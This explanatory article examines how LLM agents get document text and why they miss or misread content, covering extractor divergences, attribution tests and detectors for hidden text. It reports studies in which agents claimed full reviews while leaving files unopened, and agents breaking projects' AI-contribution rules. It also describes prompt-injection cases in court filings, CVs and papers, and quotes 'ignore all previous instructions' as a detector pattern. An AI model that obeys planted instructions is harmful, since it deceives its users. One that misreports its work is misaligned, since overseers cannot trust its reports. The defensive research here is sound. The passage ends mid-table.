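# Detecting document content that language model agents ignore or read differently from human reviewers

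## How a document reaches a language model agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is. It produces sentences by picking a piece, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools to do things such as open a file, search a folder or send an email. The result of one step becomes input to the next. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop".

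People increasingly give language model agents documents that they would once have read themselves. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) cites a survey in which 40% of US workers who use AI chatbots on the job had used them to summarise information from documents. A person who opens a file and an agent that processes the same file can end up with different contents, and the agent's answer may show no sign of it. Finding where the difference arose requires knowing how the agent gets from the file to its answer. Suppose a tenant gives an agent a forty-page lease, saved as a PDF, and asks for a letter ending the tenancy with the correct notice period.

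### From file to text

Software has to convert the lease on the tenant's disk before a model can process it. It can make a picture of each page, for models that accept pictures, or run an extractor, a program that pulls the characters out of the file. Anthropic's *PDF support* describes a system that does both for PDFs sent to Claude, supplying an image of each page along with the page's extracted text. For Office files, which store a document as a ZIP archive of linked markup files, extraction is the main method. According to Li, it costs roughly a hundredth as much as rendering the pages and processing the images.

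An extractor's code determines which parts of the file it includes, whether it applies display rules such as number formats, and how it orders text that the page arranges in two dimensions. Word and Excel use their own code for these steps when they display the file, so the extracted text may not match what appears on screen.

An agent often starts with only a file name and a reading tool, and fetches the contents itself. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, its coding agent Claude Code reads a PDF of more than ten pages in ranges of at most twenty pages, so the lease needs at least two calls. If a text file exceeds the tool's size limit, the tool returns the beginning of the file with a notice of how much the model has received and how to request more. The model then either requests more or continues without the rest.

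### Tokens and context

Before the model can process the lease, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that an English token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) shows one of the company's encodings splitting "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Because tokens include spaces and preserve capitalisation, "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front of it can be three different tokens, though a person sees the same word each time.

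The context is all the text available to a model when it produces an output: standing instructions, the user's request, the contents of opened files, the results of tool calls and the model's own earlier output. Its maximum size is called the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists windows of up to a million tokens for several Claude models. The lease fits in a window of that size, since its text takes up between 60,000 and 120,000 tokens at Anthropic's estimate of 1,500 to 3,000 text tokens per PDF page, before counting the page images.

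A document that fits in the context window may not stay there. Each step of an agent's run adds to the context, and when the window is nearly full, many systems replace the history with a summary, in a process called compaction. The exact words of the notice clause can then disappear from the context, even though the agent opened the right page earlier.

### From context to output

Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the transformer, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out its steps. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to each of them. Part of what it adds comes from attention, the operation that moves information between positions in the text. For the token at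 position i, one attention unit (a "head") computes

update at i = sum over all j ≤ i of aᵢⱼ × (xⱼ W)

where xⱼ is the current vector at position j, W is a table of numbers fixed in training, and aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, a positive number that sets how much position i takes from position j. The weights for a given i add up to 1. In "The tenant shall return the keys. They must be labelled", a head might put most of the weight for "They" on "keys". A second component in each layer, the feed-forward network, then transforms each position's vector separately.

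Because j never exceeds i, information flows only forwards through the text. If the lease comes before the tenant's question, the model processes the lease without any information from the question, then uses the lease when it processes the question.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

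P(token k) = e^(score of k) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Suppose only two candidates were in play for the next word of the letter, "three" with a score of 2 and "two" with a score of 0. Softmax would give them 88% and 12%. The system picks a token, appends it to the context and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole output Y, made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, given a context C, is therefore a product:

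P(Y | C) = P(y₁ | C) × P(y₂ | C, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | C, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

A tool call is also text that the model generates. It names a tool and gives its inputs, and the surrounding software runs the tool and puts the result into the context. So a clause in the lease can affect which page the agent opens next, or whether it emails the letter, just as it affects the letter's wording.

### Four faults

If the letter gives the wrong notice period, the simplest explanation is that the agent never opened the relevant part of the document, for example because the clause is on page 31 and the agent stopped after page 20. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 158 multiple-choice questions that required running a geochemistry simulator. When the simulator's report came as a file with a table of contents, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 left it unopened in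 42–60% of runs and mostly answered from other files that they had set the simulator to write. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the report unopened in about one run in ten. Tool limits also make it easier for agents to miss content. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) gets 2,000 lines of a file by default, and only the beginning and end of long command output.

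Conversion can also drop or change content. In an example from Li, a budget cell stores $1,000,000, but its display format divides the number by a thousand. An office manager opens the file in Excel, sees a total of $1,000 and approves it, while the agent that processes the same file works with $1,000,000 because the extractor returns the stored value. Li calls such a mismatch an extraction divergence. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) documents the same problem in PDFs.

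A passage can reach the context intact and still not affect the output. For example, an agent given a company travel policy with a meal allowance of €35 a day might fill in the expense form with €50, a figure common elsewhere. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested for this by replacing a fact in the supplied passages, usually a date, with a false one and asking the question again. A model that repeats the original value must have taken it from in-weight knowledge, meaning what it learned in training. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test came from in-weight knowledge. The rate varied with the size of the change. For the largest model, it was 8.5% when the false date was two to five years off and 17.6% when it was more than a century off. These were small models from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's systems, but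 the test works on any model whose input one can edit.

A model's accuracy can also depend on where a problem appears in the context. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, moved a school maths problem from the end of a 64,000-token context to the middle, among other problems with worked solutions. Accuracy fell from 96% to 8% for Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash. Three of four newer models stayed within six points of their scores with the problem at the end, but all four lost between 16 and 56 points when the surrounding problems were unanswered. In a shorter context of 8,000 tokens, repeating the problem at the end brought every model back to within four points of normal, so the failures came from the problem's position and not from an inability to solve it.

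In the remaining fault, the agent has the right words and its output depends on them, but it understands them differently from the people who wrote and approved the document. For example, the minutes of a British committee state that a member "tabled" a motion, which in Britain means put it forward for discussion. The agent reports that the committee shelved the motion, which is what the word means in the United States. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists evidence that agents misread separately from evidence that they had but ignored or failed to share.

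Neglect and misreading can be hard to tell apart, since both produce a wrong answer despite a correct source. *Know It, Act on It* (2026), which tests agents that should remember users' preferences, distinguishes them in steps. If the agent fails, the experimenters insert the part of the conversation containing the preference into its context. If it fails again, they insert the preference in plain words, such as "This user has a pollen allergy". If the agent then succeeds, it had the conversation in its context but could not extract the preference from it. A third failure means that it had the plain statement and did not apply it.

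Whether agents fail mostly because they don't find the evidence or because they don't use it seems to depend heavily on the task. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) sorted the wrong answers of six search agents by whether the agent had found any of the key documents. For five of the six, most errors came from never finding any. *MemTrace* (2026), which studies long-term memory, suggests the opposite. The system solved 59 of 300 test questions, and the needed evidence was within reach for 220 of the unsolved questions and out of reach for the other 21. "Within reach" means that a simple search tool could find the evidence, so in some of the 220 the text may still never have entered the context.

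### When a passage counts as ignored

In everyday speech, to ignore something is to fail to notice it. That is hard to apply to a transformer, where every token in the context normally enters the calculation with some weight. A usable definition has to be counterfactual, that is, about what would have happened without the passage. Take an output Y that the model has produced from context C, delete passage c, and compute the probability of the same output again:

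D(c) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without c)

The passage c counts as ignored for that output if D(c) lies between −ε and +ε, where ε is a tolerance chosen beforehand. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) call the difference D(c) the leave-one-out score in *AttriBoT*. Much of the work on context attribution, which estimates how much each part of the context contributed to an output, builds on this score.

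In an invented example, Y is the single word "three" in the tenant's letter, and the model gives it a probability of 0.90. Removing the notice clause lowers the probability to 0.03, so D is ln 30, or about 3.4. Removing only the parking clause lowers it to 0.89, so D is about 0.01. With a tolerance of 0.1, which allows the probability to change by roughly a tenth, the model counts as having used the notice clause and ignored the parking clause. A tolerance of zero would be useless because almost any deletion changes the probability slightly.

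The choice of Y matters as much as the tolerance. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so long outputs give larger differences, and *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) corrects for this by dividing by the number of tokens. But averaging can hide a clause that matters. If the letter runs to 300 tokens and only "three" depends on the notice clause, the average is 3.4/300, or about 0.01, and the notice clause appears to have as little effect as the one on parking. It is better to measure at the disputed word. Abbas and colleagues found that this distinguished answers taken from the passages from those taken from memory more effectively than measuring over the whole sentence.

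The definition concerns the text of a passage, not the knowledge in it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) draws this distinction. If the lease gives the notice period on page 31 and again in a schedule at the back, deleting either copy changes little. If the model would have assumed that period anyway, deleting both may change little. By the definition, the model ignored the clause, even though the letter is correct. This is still useful to know, because the same model may get the notice period wrong in a lease where it is unusual.

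Ignoring a passage is not a fault in itself. The clause on pets in a lease has no bearing on a notice letter, and it would be worrying if deleting the clause changed the letter an agent wrote. But if the same agent is asked whether the tenant may keep a dog, ignoring that clause is a serious error. Liu and colleagues note that in tasks such as summarising and answering questions, only a few parts of the context usually have much influence on the response, so most of any long document counts as ignored for most outputs. Calling this a fault requires a judgement, from a human reader or an answer key, that the output should have depended on the passage.

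An agent can also use a passage by rejecting it, since an objection depends on the passage as much as agreement would. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, the largest model's answers for about a quarter of all records contained the planted false value, the value it had learned in training and an objection to the source.

Deleting text reveals nothing about a page that never entered the model's context, and a large score does not show how the model interpreted the words. Detecting each fault therefore requires a different kind of evidence.

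| Fault | Evidence that can reveal it |
|---|---|
| The agent never opens the part | Records of its tool calls; tests with a known fact placed in that part |
| Conversion drops or changes the content | Comparison of the displayed page with the extracted text |
| The passage is in the context but the output does not depend on it | Deleting or altering the passage; measurements inside the model |
| The agent uses the passage in a sense a human reader would not give it | Comparison of the model's interpretation with those of human readers |

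## Comparing the displayed page with the text the model receives

A mismatch between the displayed page and the extracted text exists before the model processes the text, so a person can look for it without access to the model. The person displays the document as its reader would see it, extracts the text as the agent's software would, and compares the two. This is difficult in practice because commercial services rarely show users the text they extract, and ordinary files contain so many harmless differences that people would soon switch off a tool that reported them all. The comparison also covers only what the software extracted, so pages the agent never requested require other evidence.

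### Why a valid file can have two versions of its contents

Word, Excel and PowerPoint files follow a standard called Office Open XML, which keeps a document's content separate from the rules for displaying it. Word also stores headers, footers and footnotes outside the main body of the text. If a lease has an exception to the notice period in a footnote, an extractor that opens only the body misses the exception. Other extractors return text that Word leaves off the page, such as text the author marked as hidden.

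Extractors can also return text in the wrong order. A PowerPoint file records where each text box sits on a slide but not the order in which to read the boxes, so each extractor needs its own rule. In an example from Li, three boxes in a row read "Contractor indemnifies Client". Some extractors return the same words as "Client indemnifies Contractor", which reverses the obligation.

PDFs separate display from text even more thoroughly. A viewer displays a page by drawing shapes from a font, while extraction software looks up which characters those shapes stand for, usually in a table inside the file. The table may not match the shapes, and if it is missing, extractors use rules that vary by program. A PDF can also contain replacement text for a passage, which some extractors return instead of the displayed words. These features are meant to support searching, copying and accessibility. According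 to *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, the PDF standard doesn't require the displayed and extracted versions to match.

### The $1,000 budget

In the budget spreadsheet, the cell for the total holds the number 1,000,000 and an index that points to an entry in a separate list of styles. The entry tells Excel to divide the number by 1,000 and add a dollar sign:

1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000, displayed as $1,000

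Many people use cell formats to display figures in thousands. An extractor that ignores the format returns the stored number, so the check has to compare the extracted number with the displayed value. Comparing it with the stored number would reveal no discrepancy.

The displayed value is not always the true one. For example, a stored value of 1,000,000 might be displayed as $1,000 in a column headed "thousands of dollars". A careful reader would correctly read this as a million dollars, but a model that receives the same heading next to 1,000,000 could read it as a billion. A comparison can show that the two versions differ, but someone still has to work out which is correct.

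*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* gives two conditions for safe extraction. V(D) is the set of claims a person can see in document D, and Xₑ(D) is the set of claims in the text that extractor e returns.

- Soundness: Xₑ(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it.
- Completeness: Xₑ(D) leaves out no claim in V(D) whose absence would change the result of the task.

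A claim is material if including, omitting or contradicting it changes the answer. The budget fails both soundness and completeness, because the extracted text omits the displayed total and contradicts it. A report whose extracted text includes a hidden claim of security certification fails only soundness. A pump manual whose extracted text omits the footer giving the maximum pressure fails only completeness, and a search for hidden text would not find the problem.

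Both conditions depend on the task. For example, losing a page number from a footer matters only if someone asks what is on page 12. They also depend on who is viewing the document. Li compares the extracted text with what a particular application displays in its default view, which for PowerPoint means the slide show. Speaker notes therefore count as invisible, although a colleague editing the slides may well have them open. An organisation that wants to check its files has to decide which reader's view to compare with the extracted text.

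### What ten extractors return

To test extractors, Li built files with a unique string in each location that could hold text, ran each extractor on them and searched the output for the strings. If a string from a hidden row appeared, the extractor had exposed text that a reader would not see, and if a footer's string was missing, it had dropped or altered text that a reader would see. Li found the locations by analysing the extractors' source code. An ordinary search of the code found only two kinds of element that python-pptx, a PowerPoint library, could extract from a file, while an analysis that followed the library's internal declarations found 179.

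Li tested ten widely used open-source extractors and found 31 locations that at least one of them handled differently from the default view. Extractors returned invisible text at 19 of these locations and dropped visible text at 12. PowerPoint extractors mostly returned invisible text. Microsoft's markitdown returned nine kinds, including speaker notes, hidden slides and text placed off the slide. Word extractors mostly dropped visible text, and two of them lost six kinds, including headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes.

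The extractors also changed some of the text they extracted. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors returned 1,000,000 for the budget total, and only Apache Tika returned $1,000. On a slide with four boxes that a person would read as A B C D, two extractors returned C A D B, two returned B A D C, and only Docling returned the right order. All six Word extractors joined neighbouring fragments of a word. This is normally correct, but if a hidden "un" precedes a visible "authorized", the model receives "unauthorized".

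These features are common in ordinary files. Li drew 2,229 of them from an established research collection and from government open-data portals:

| File type | Feature | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets (917) | Number format that materially changes the displayed value | 7% |
| | Hidden sheet | 6% |
| | Hidden row | 5% |
| Word documents (1,000) | Footer | 56% |
| | Header | 24% |
| | Footnote | 13% |
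| | Hidden text | 7% |
| Presentations (312) | Speaker notes | 71% |
| | Text off the slide | 5% |

The percentages count features that can cause a divergence, and most of those footers presumably contain nothing that would change an answer. Government files may also not resemble a company's contracts. The sample gives no rate for reading-order errors because the standard doesn't define a correct order. Even so, 7% of spreadsheets displayed a materially different value, which is a high rate for anyone who uses an agent on accounts.

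### Eight products and one controlled experiment

In October 2026, Li tested five kinds of misleading file on four chat assistants and four coding agents, with ten trials of each kind of file on each product. In 64% of the 400 trials, the response adopted the wrong reading without mentioning any discrepancy.

| What differs | The reader sees | The extracted text contains | Trials misled |
|---|---|---|---|
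| Number format | $1,000 | 1,000,000 | 88% |
| Hidden claim | No security certification | "SOC 2 Type II certification" | 65% |
| Hidden prefix | "authorized" | "unauthorized" | 61% |
| Dropped footer | Maximum pressure of 80 psi | No pressure limit | 58% |
| Order of text boxes | "Contractor indemnifies Client" | "Client indemnifies Contractor" | 50% |

The files misled Gemini in every trial, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot in 80% of trials, and ChatGPT in 40%. Among the coding agents, the rates were 86% for GitHub Copilot CLI, 82% for Codex, 24% for Claude Code and 22% for Google's Antigravity. Li attributes the differences among the coding agents to how they opened the files, which their tool calls showed. Copilot CLI and Codex worked from standard extracted text. Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the archive and looked at the markup, and in some trials Antigravity reported that the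 cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000. But neither agent was consistently this thorough. Claude Code gave the wrong total in all ten of its number-format trials, and Antigravity missed the footer in all ten of its pump-manual trials.

It would be wrong to read the 64% as a risk for ordinary documents.

Li used only a few files of each kind and built them to mislead, so the figure applies only to these products and those files. The gap between Claude and Claude Code is harder to interpret because the chat assistants received a plain request for a summary, while the coding agents received a specific task for each document.

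In a second experiment, Li isolated the cause by keeping the model and prompt fixed and changing only the extracted text. The text was either markitdown's output for the misleading file or the extracted text of a clean file with the same visible content. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 each answered four questions ten times under each condition. Every answer was wrong with the misleading text and right with the clean text. Li left out the slide with the reversed clause because its order depends on the extractor. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the budget total against the line items and found that they added up, because the extractor had returned both without their formats.

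The result rules out a reasoning error as the explanation. It doesn't show that models can't avoid the mistake, because the prompt told them to use only the extracted text and they had no file to reopen. Li's tests of Notion, a document application that lets users choose among several models, suggest that checking the rendered document helps. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked from extracted text alone, and all five kinds of file misled them. Grok-4.6-xhigh also had a vision model process the rendered document, and none of the five misled it.

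### PDFs on sixteen processing systems and seven services

The work on PDFs in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* started from a machine-readable version of the PDF standard. The researchers had a language model propose places where programs might disagree. They then ran the candidates through several PDF programs, kept those that produced stable differences and merged the ones with a common cause. That left 25 distinct gaps between display and extraction:

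- In 3, the file declares text that differs from the shapes on the page.
- In 11, extractors return text that the page doesn't show.
- In 3, the visible words come out in a different order.
- In 8, font information is missing or incomplete, and extractors recover the wrong characters.

The researchers tested 16 PDF processing systems, and each of the 25 gaps caused a divergence in at least one. Ten of the systems can both display pages and extract text, so their displayed pages could be compared with their own extracted text. Adobe Acrobat was the most consistent, diverging on 9 gaps, while PDFium diverged on 22.

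The researchers then sent PDFs to seven commercial services through their APIs. They counted a gap as exposed if it changed the answer in at least one of ten calls. This rule is generous, but most exposed gaps changed the answer in eight or more calls. Gemini 3 had the fewest exposed gaps, at 12 of 25, and GPT-5.4 had the most, at 21. When the researchers removed the gaps from the files and left the visible text alone, none of 1,260 runs produced the false answer. They took these measurements in March 2026, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

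The age of the models may matter less than it seems, because the gaps varied with the software that converted the PDFs. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had the same 15 gaps despite differing considerably in ability. GPT-5.4 had 21 gaps through OpenAI's interface and 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud. A test of how a model handles PDFs in one product is therefore weak evidence of how the same model handles them in another.

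Even a single product can process files differently depending on their length. In Gemini's web chat, none of the 25 gaps worked on PDFs of 1, 40 or 80 pages, which fits a system that processes images of the pages. At 120 pages, 21 of them worked. The service had apparently switched to extracted text without notifying the user. A test on a 40-page document would therefore have missed the problem in a 120-page one.

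Test files can also help an outsider work out how a closed service extracts text. Extractors make different mistakes, so their output from a four-page PDF was enough to tell all 16 systems apart. The result is less exact on a commercial service because later processing can alter the text, but it indicates which version of a page is likely to reach the model.

### Hidden text in filings, CVs and papers

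Most known cases outside the laboratory involve hidden text, often as part of a prompt injection, an attempt to divert a model by planting instructions in material it will process. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) describes a Connecticut case in which a man suing a medical company without a lawyer put instructions in tiny white type throughout a court filing, telling any AI system to agree with him. A court employee noticed that two documents had more white space than his others and looked closer. The court did not use AI to process documents, but it still revoked his right to file electronically, according to *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a note on *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group* by the law firm Holland & Hart. *AI Prompt Injections* (Mintz, 2026) reports that a court in Brazil fined two lawyers for white text aimed at its AI tools.

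Reviewers can't rely on odd white space to reveal hidden text, and it would not have revealed a changed number format. The best evidence of how common hidden text is comes from job applications. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 CVs collected by the recruitment company hireEZ. About 1% contained text that the applicant had apparently hidden on purpose. More than 90% of the hidden passages contained no instructions, only material such as lists of skills or invented experience, so a filter that looks for commands would miss them.

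Hidden instructions in academic papers can also have a legitimate purpose. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv with concealed instructions to AI reviewers, such as a command to give a positive review. The following year, ICML, a large machine learning conference, used the same method to catch reviewers. Its *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) explains that the organisers put hidden instructions in submitted PDFs that would subtly mark any review written with a language model. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that just under 500 papers were rejected over violations of the policy. A detector that treats hidden instructions as proof that an author cheated would have flagged every paper submitted to the conference.

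Checking for hidden text therefore flags honest files and misses many misleading ones. It would flag most presentations for their speaker notes alone, but it would miss the $1,000 budget and the reversed indemnity clause, which contain no hidden text. Hidden text also matters only if the extractor returns it, which varies by program.

A filter that searches the extracted text for suspicious sentences can't distinguish a hidden instruction from one that a security manual prints openly as an example, because extraction discards colour, size and position. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) tested this on 29,322 generated PDFs, many of them in pairs that differed in whether they contained a hidden instruction. PromptGuard, a filter that received only the extracted text, missed many of the instructions. Models that used only the PDF's structure also did poorly on the paired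 files. A detector that combined structure with text reached an F1 score of 0.960, where 1 would mean catching every bad file with no false alarms. The files were all one-page documents from a single generator, and Thienpreecha and Subramanian warn that the score doesn't establish how well the detector would work on real PDFs.

### Prism: calculating what Office would display

Li's own tool, Prism, avoids the question of whether a passage looks suspicious. It calculates what the reader would see and supplies that to the model. For a file f, its main component computes

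C(f) = serialise(order(display(visible(atoms(f)))))

The calculation starts with the innermost step, "atoms", which collects the pieces of text, numbers and positioned objects from the archive. "Visible" removes whatever the default view hides, including white text if the page behind it is white. "Display" applies the formats, which turns the stored 1,000,000 into $1,000. "Order" arranges the pieces by the rules of the standard, and "serialise" joins them into text. The main body refers to the pump manual's footer, so Office would print it and the footer stays in the text.

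The file alone doesn't always determine what the reader sees. In Li's example, a paragraph says "the contract is valid" and a floating text box says "not", so the meaning depends on where the application puts the box. For such cases, Prism renders the document with two programs, LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look, and has a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, transcribe each picture. If the text appears in the same order in both transcriptions, Prism uses the result. Otherwise, it marks the passage as ambiguous. Agreement is good evidence but not proof, because both programs can make the same mistake.

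Li generated 28 more misleading files, seven for each of the four mechanisms that Prism's main component handles. Prism recovered the displayed contents of all 28. When three models answered questions about the files, the ordinary extracted text misled them in all 84 answers, while Prism's text misled them in none. This is a strong result for those four mechanisms, but Li made both the files and the tool, and the files contained only the kinds of divergence that Prism was built to handle.

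Prism can also run as a checker, comparing another extractor's output with its own reconstruction. This suits coding agents, which choose their own tools. In this mode, Prism flagged 5 of 193 harmless files (2.6%), though several of the five did contain a real divergence, such as text outside the visible slide. If one file in a hundred were deliberately misleading, as with the CVs, the checker would raise about 26 false alarms and at most 10 real ones per 1,000 files. A person could review those 36 files, but blocking them all automatically would frustrate many honest senders.

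The main component takes about 0.5 milliseconds per document, while the rendering check takes about 12 seconds. In Li's sample of real files, about 4% of spreadsheets and 21% of Word documents contained something that might need rendering, compared with 99% of presentations. Checking a thousand presentations one after another would therefore take more than three hours.

Prism's main component doesn't yet cover text in Excel charts or most of the content of PowerPoint files. It also missed text in a 0.5-point font, and Li has not tested whether the rendering check would catch such text from the image. The checker accepts lines in a different order, because many harmless presentations have them, so it can miss a reversed clause if each box forms its own line.

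### PhantomLint: comparing suspicious passages with the page

Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, takes a narrower target, hidden instructions to language models in PDFs and web pages. The tool works through a document one block of text at a time:

1. It compares the block with a list of ten phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", using a small language model to find passages with a similar meaning.
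2. If a passage matches, it makes an image of the smallest area of the page that contains the block.
3. It runs optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of writing into text, on that image.
4. It lists the words that are in the extracted text but missing from the OCR result.
5. It reports a hidden instruction if the missing words overlap with the suspicious passage.

The third and fourth steps depend on what the page shows, so the tool doesn't need a rule for each way of hiding text. It runs these steps only on suspicious passages to avoid running OCR on everything, but it still took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop.

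Murray evaluated PhantomLint on 3,402 documents. The tool raised three alarms on the 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, all false, which gives the reported false positive rate of about 0.092%. The other documents were 26 artificial test files and 119 real documents containing instructions to language models. PhantomLint found the hidden instruction in all 113 real documents that had one and raised no alarm on the 6 whose instructions were visible.

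The perfect score on the 113 documents is weak evidence that the tool can detect instructions in unfamiliar wording, because Murray found most of those documents by searching the web for well-known phrases, several of which are also on the tool's list. No one checked the 3,257 conference papers by hand for instructions that the tool had missed.

A longer list of phrases would help PhantomLint detect new wording but would not fix its larger gaps. An invented qualification in a CV may not resemble an instruction, so the first step would miss it. The tool also checks only whether the extracted text appears on the page, not the reverse, so a footer missing from the extracted text never triggers it. PhantomLint's false alarm rate is low partly because it checks for so few kinds of problem, so comparing its 0.092% with Prism's 2.6% is not a sound basis for ranking it higher.

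### Using the rendered page itself

The most direct remedy is to process the page as an image and leave out the extracted text. The model then doesn't receive text that isn't visible on the page, and it receives a displayed total of $1,000 as $1,000. However, this approach is less accurate. *Found but Not Read* (2026) compared OCR with the exact text stored in PDFs, supplying each to models alongside images of the pages. OCR raised accuracy by 13 to 16 percentage points on the two tasks, and the exact text raised it by roughly twice as much. On average, the best block of OCR output contained 76% of the tokens in the passage needed for the answer. Some of the loss may come from passages that OCR split between blocks, but a letter based on a notice clause that is missing a quarter of its text would be unreliable.

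Models that process the image directly do better as they get larger, but the largest in one family, with eight billion parameters, still scored 23 points higher when given the exact text. Eight billion parameters is small by current standards, and the gap may be much smaller for a frontier model. Page images also take more computation to process than text, which could explain why Gemini's web chat seemed to stop using them for long files.

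OCR can also detect text that people miss. Murray found that the OCR program could read nearly white text on a white page, and blurred low-contrast areas so that the program would miss such text, as people do. Without such an adjustment, a hidden sentence can appear in both the OCR output and the text the model receives, so the comparison shows no difference.

It may be better to give the model the exact text and use the page image only to check it. One of the two detectors that Zhang and colleagues built for CVs does this by giving a vision-language model the page images and the extracted text and asking which passages are missing from the images. The other first applies rules that need little compute, based on size, colour and the amount of visible ink, then has a language model judge whether the flagged text is deliberate. HireEZ uses both. These detectors look for added text, so a version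 for contracts or manuals would also have to search for visible text that the extractor dropped.

A fast scan can select which PDFs in a large collection to put through the slower comparison. The scanner in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* looks for structures that can make the displayed text differ from the extracted text. It takes under 0.3 seconds per academic paper, compared with over 20 seconds for rendering and OCR. It recognised all 25 gaps, as expected, because the researchers had written its rules for them. It missed test files that used document metadata or invisible characters, which it was not designed to detect. It also gave high-confidence font warnings on 6.8% of academic papers, and all 30 that the researchers inspected were harmless by-products of typesetting software. Such a warning is enough reason to compare the page with the text, but not to reject the file.

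## Tests and records of what agents open and follow

A person can learn which parts of a document an agent requested, and whether it acted on them, by examining its tool calls and finished work or by repeating a task with the document changed. These methods don't require access to the inside of the model. Comparing a page with its extracted text doesn't provide this information. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, because their software logs each step and a program can check much of what they write.

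Many of these studies concern agent context files, which hold a project's standing instructions for coding agents and usually have names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The agent's software normally loads such a file into the context when a session starts, but rules in any other file reach the model only if the agent opens it.

### What the tool-call log records

An agent can open a file and receive only its first page, so a list of opened files can overstate what the model received. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, therefore counted content as read only if it appeared in a tool's output. They gave twelve models review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and checked that each job's files would fit in every model's context window. A file counted as touched if tool output contained at least one line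 that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, agents read less than half of the lines.

The researchers also planted defects in the files and recorded which lines an agent would need to read to find each one. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all of those lines had entered the context, and 1.8% when any were missing. A gap in the log is therefore strong evidence that the agent missed a fact it could not have known otherwise. Agents still failed to report about one in six defects when they had all the necessary lines in context, so a complete log is weaker evidence that the agent used the fact.

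The agent's final reply is a poor substitute for the log. In 80.4% of the runs with untouched files, the agent either claimed a full review in its reply or didn't mention the files it had skipped. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce this behaviour, so agents may skip files much less often in ordinary work.

With a full log, it is possible to work out at which stage an agent fails. In their tests with the geochemistry simulator, Zhang and colleagues measured how often the agent's simulations produced the correct value (p), how often the agent then saw that value in a tool's output (s), and how often it answered with a value it had seen (c). The stages combine as follows:

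accuracy = p × s × c + share of answers that were right without the value in view

Suppose p is 0.9, s is 0.6 and c is 0.95, so the product is about 0.51. If the agent used every value it saw, c would be 1 and the product would rise only to 0.54. Raising s to 0.9 instead would bring the product to 0.77. In this invented case, most of the loss comes from output the agent never looked at.

The last term in the formula covers guesses and other answers that happened to be right. *Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026), which tests whether agents learn how their tools behave, tracks a longer chain of events and has the same difficulty. An agent may gather evidence, not have it available when it acts, and still act correctly. A log of evidence followed by a correct action therefore doesn't prove that the evidence caused the action.

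### A policy file that agents rarely open

Many open-source projects now have rules about contributions made with AI. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) introduces RepoComplianceBench, a test built from 106 reported software problems in 49 such projects. Each project's rule either banned AI contributions, required contributors to disclose AI use, required them to run certain checks, or reserved a step for a human. The agent received a copy of the project and a request to fix the problem, then prepared a contribution with a written description. A program and a language model judged the agent's log and the result against the rule.

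Agents given no further help opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs, or 3.5%. This count excludes projects where the agent's software loaded the rule automatically. Of the 248 violations, 242 came from runs where the agent never opened the file.

Those figures suggest that agents break the rules because they don't find them. To test this, Yang and colleagues brought the rule to the agent's attention more directly. In the reminder condition, the automatically loaded file included an instruction to comply with the project's AI policy. In the quotation condition, the file contained the rule itself. In the feedback condition, they told an agent that had failed unaided which rule it had broken and asked it to fix its submission.

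| What the rule requires | Unaided | Reminder | Quotation | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use | 17–40% | 14–60% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–84% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Make no AI contribution | 0% | 0–3% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
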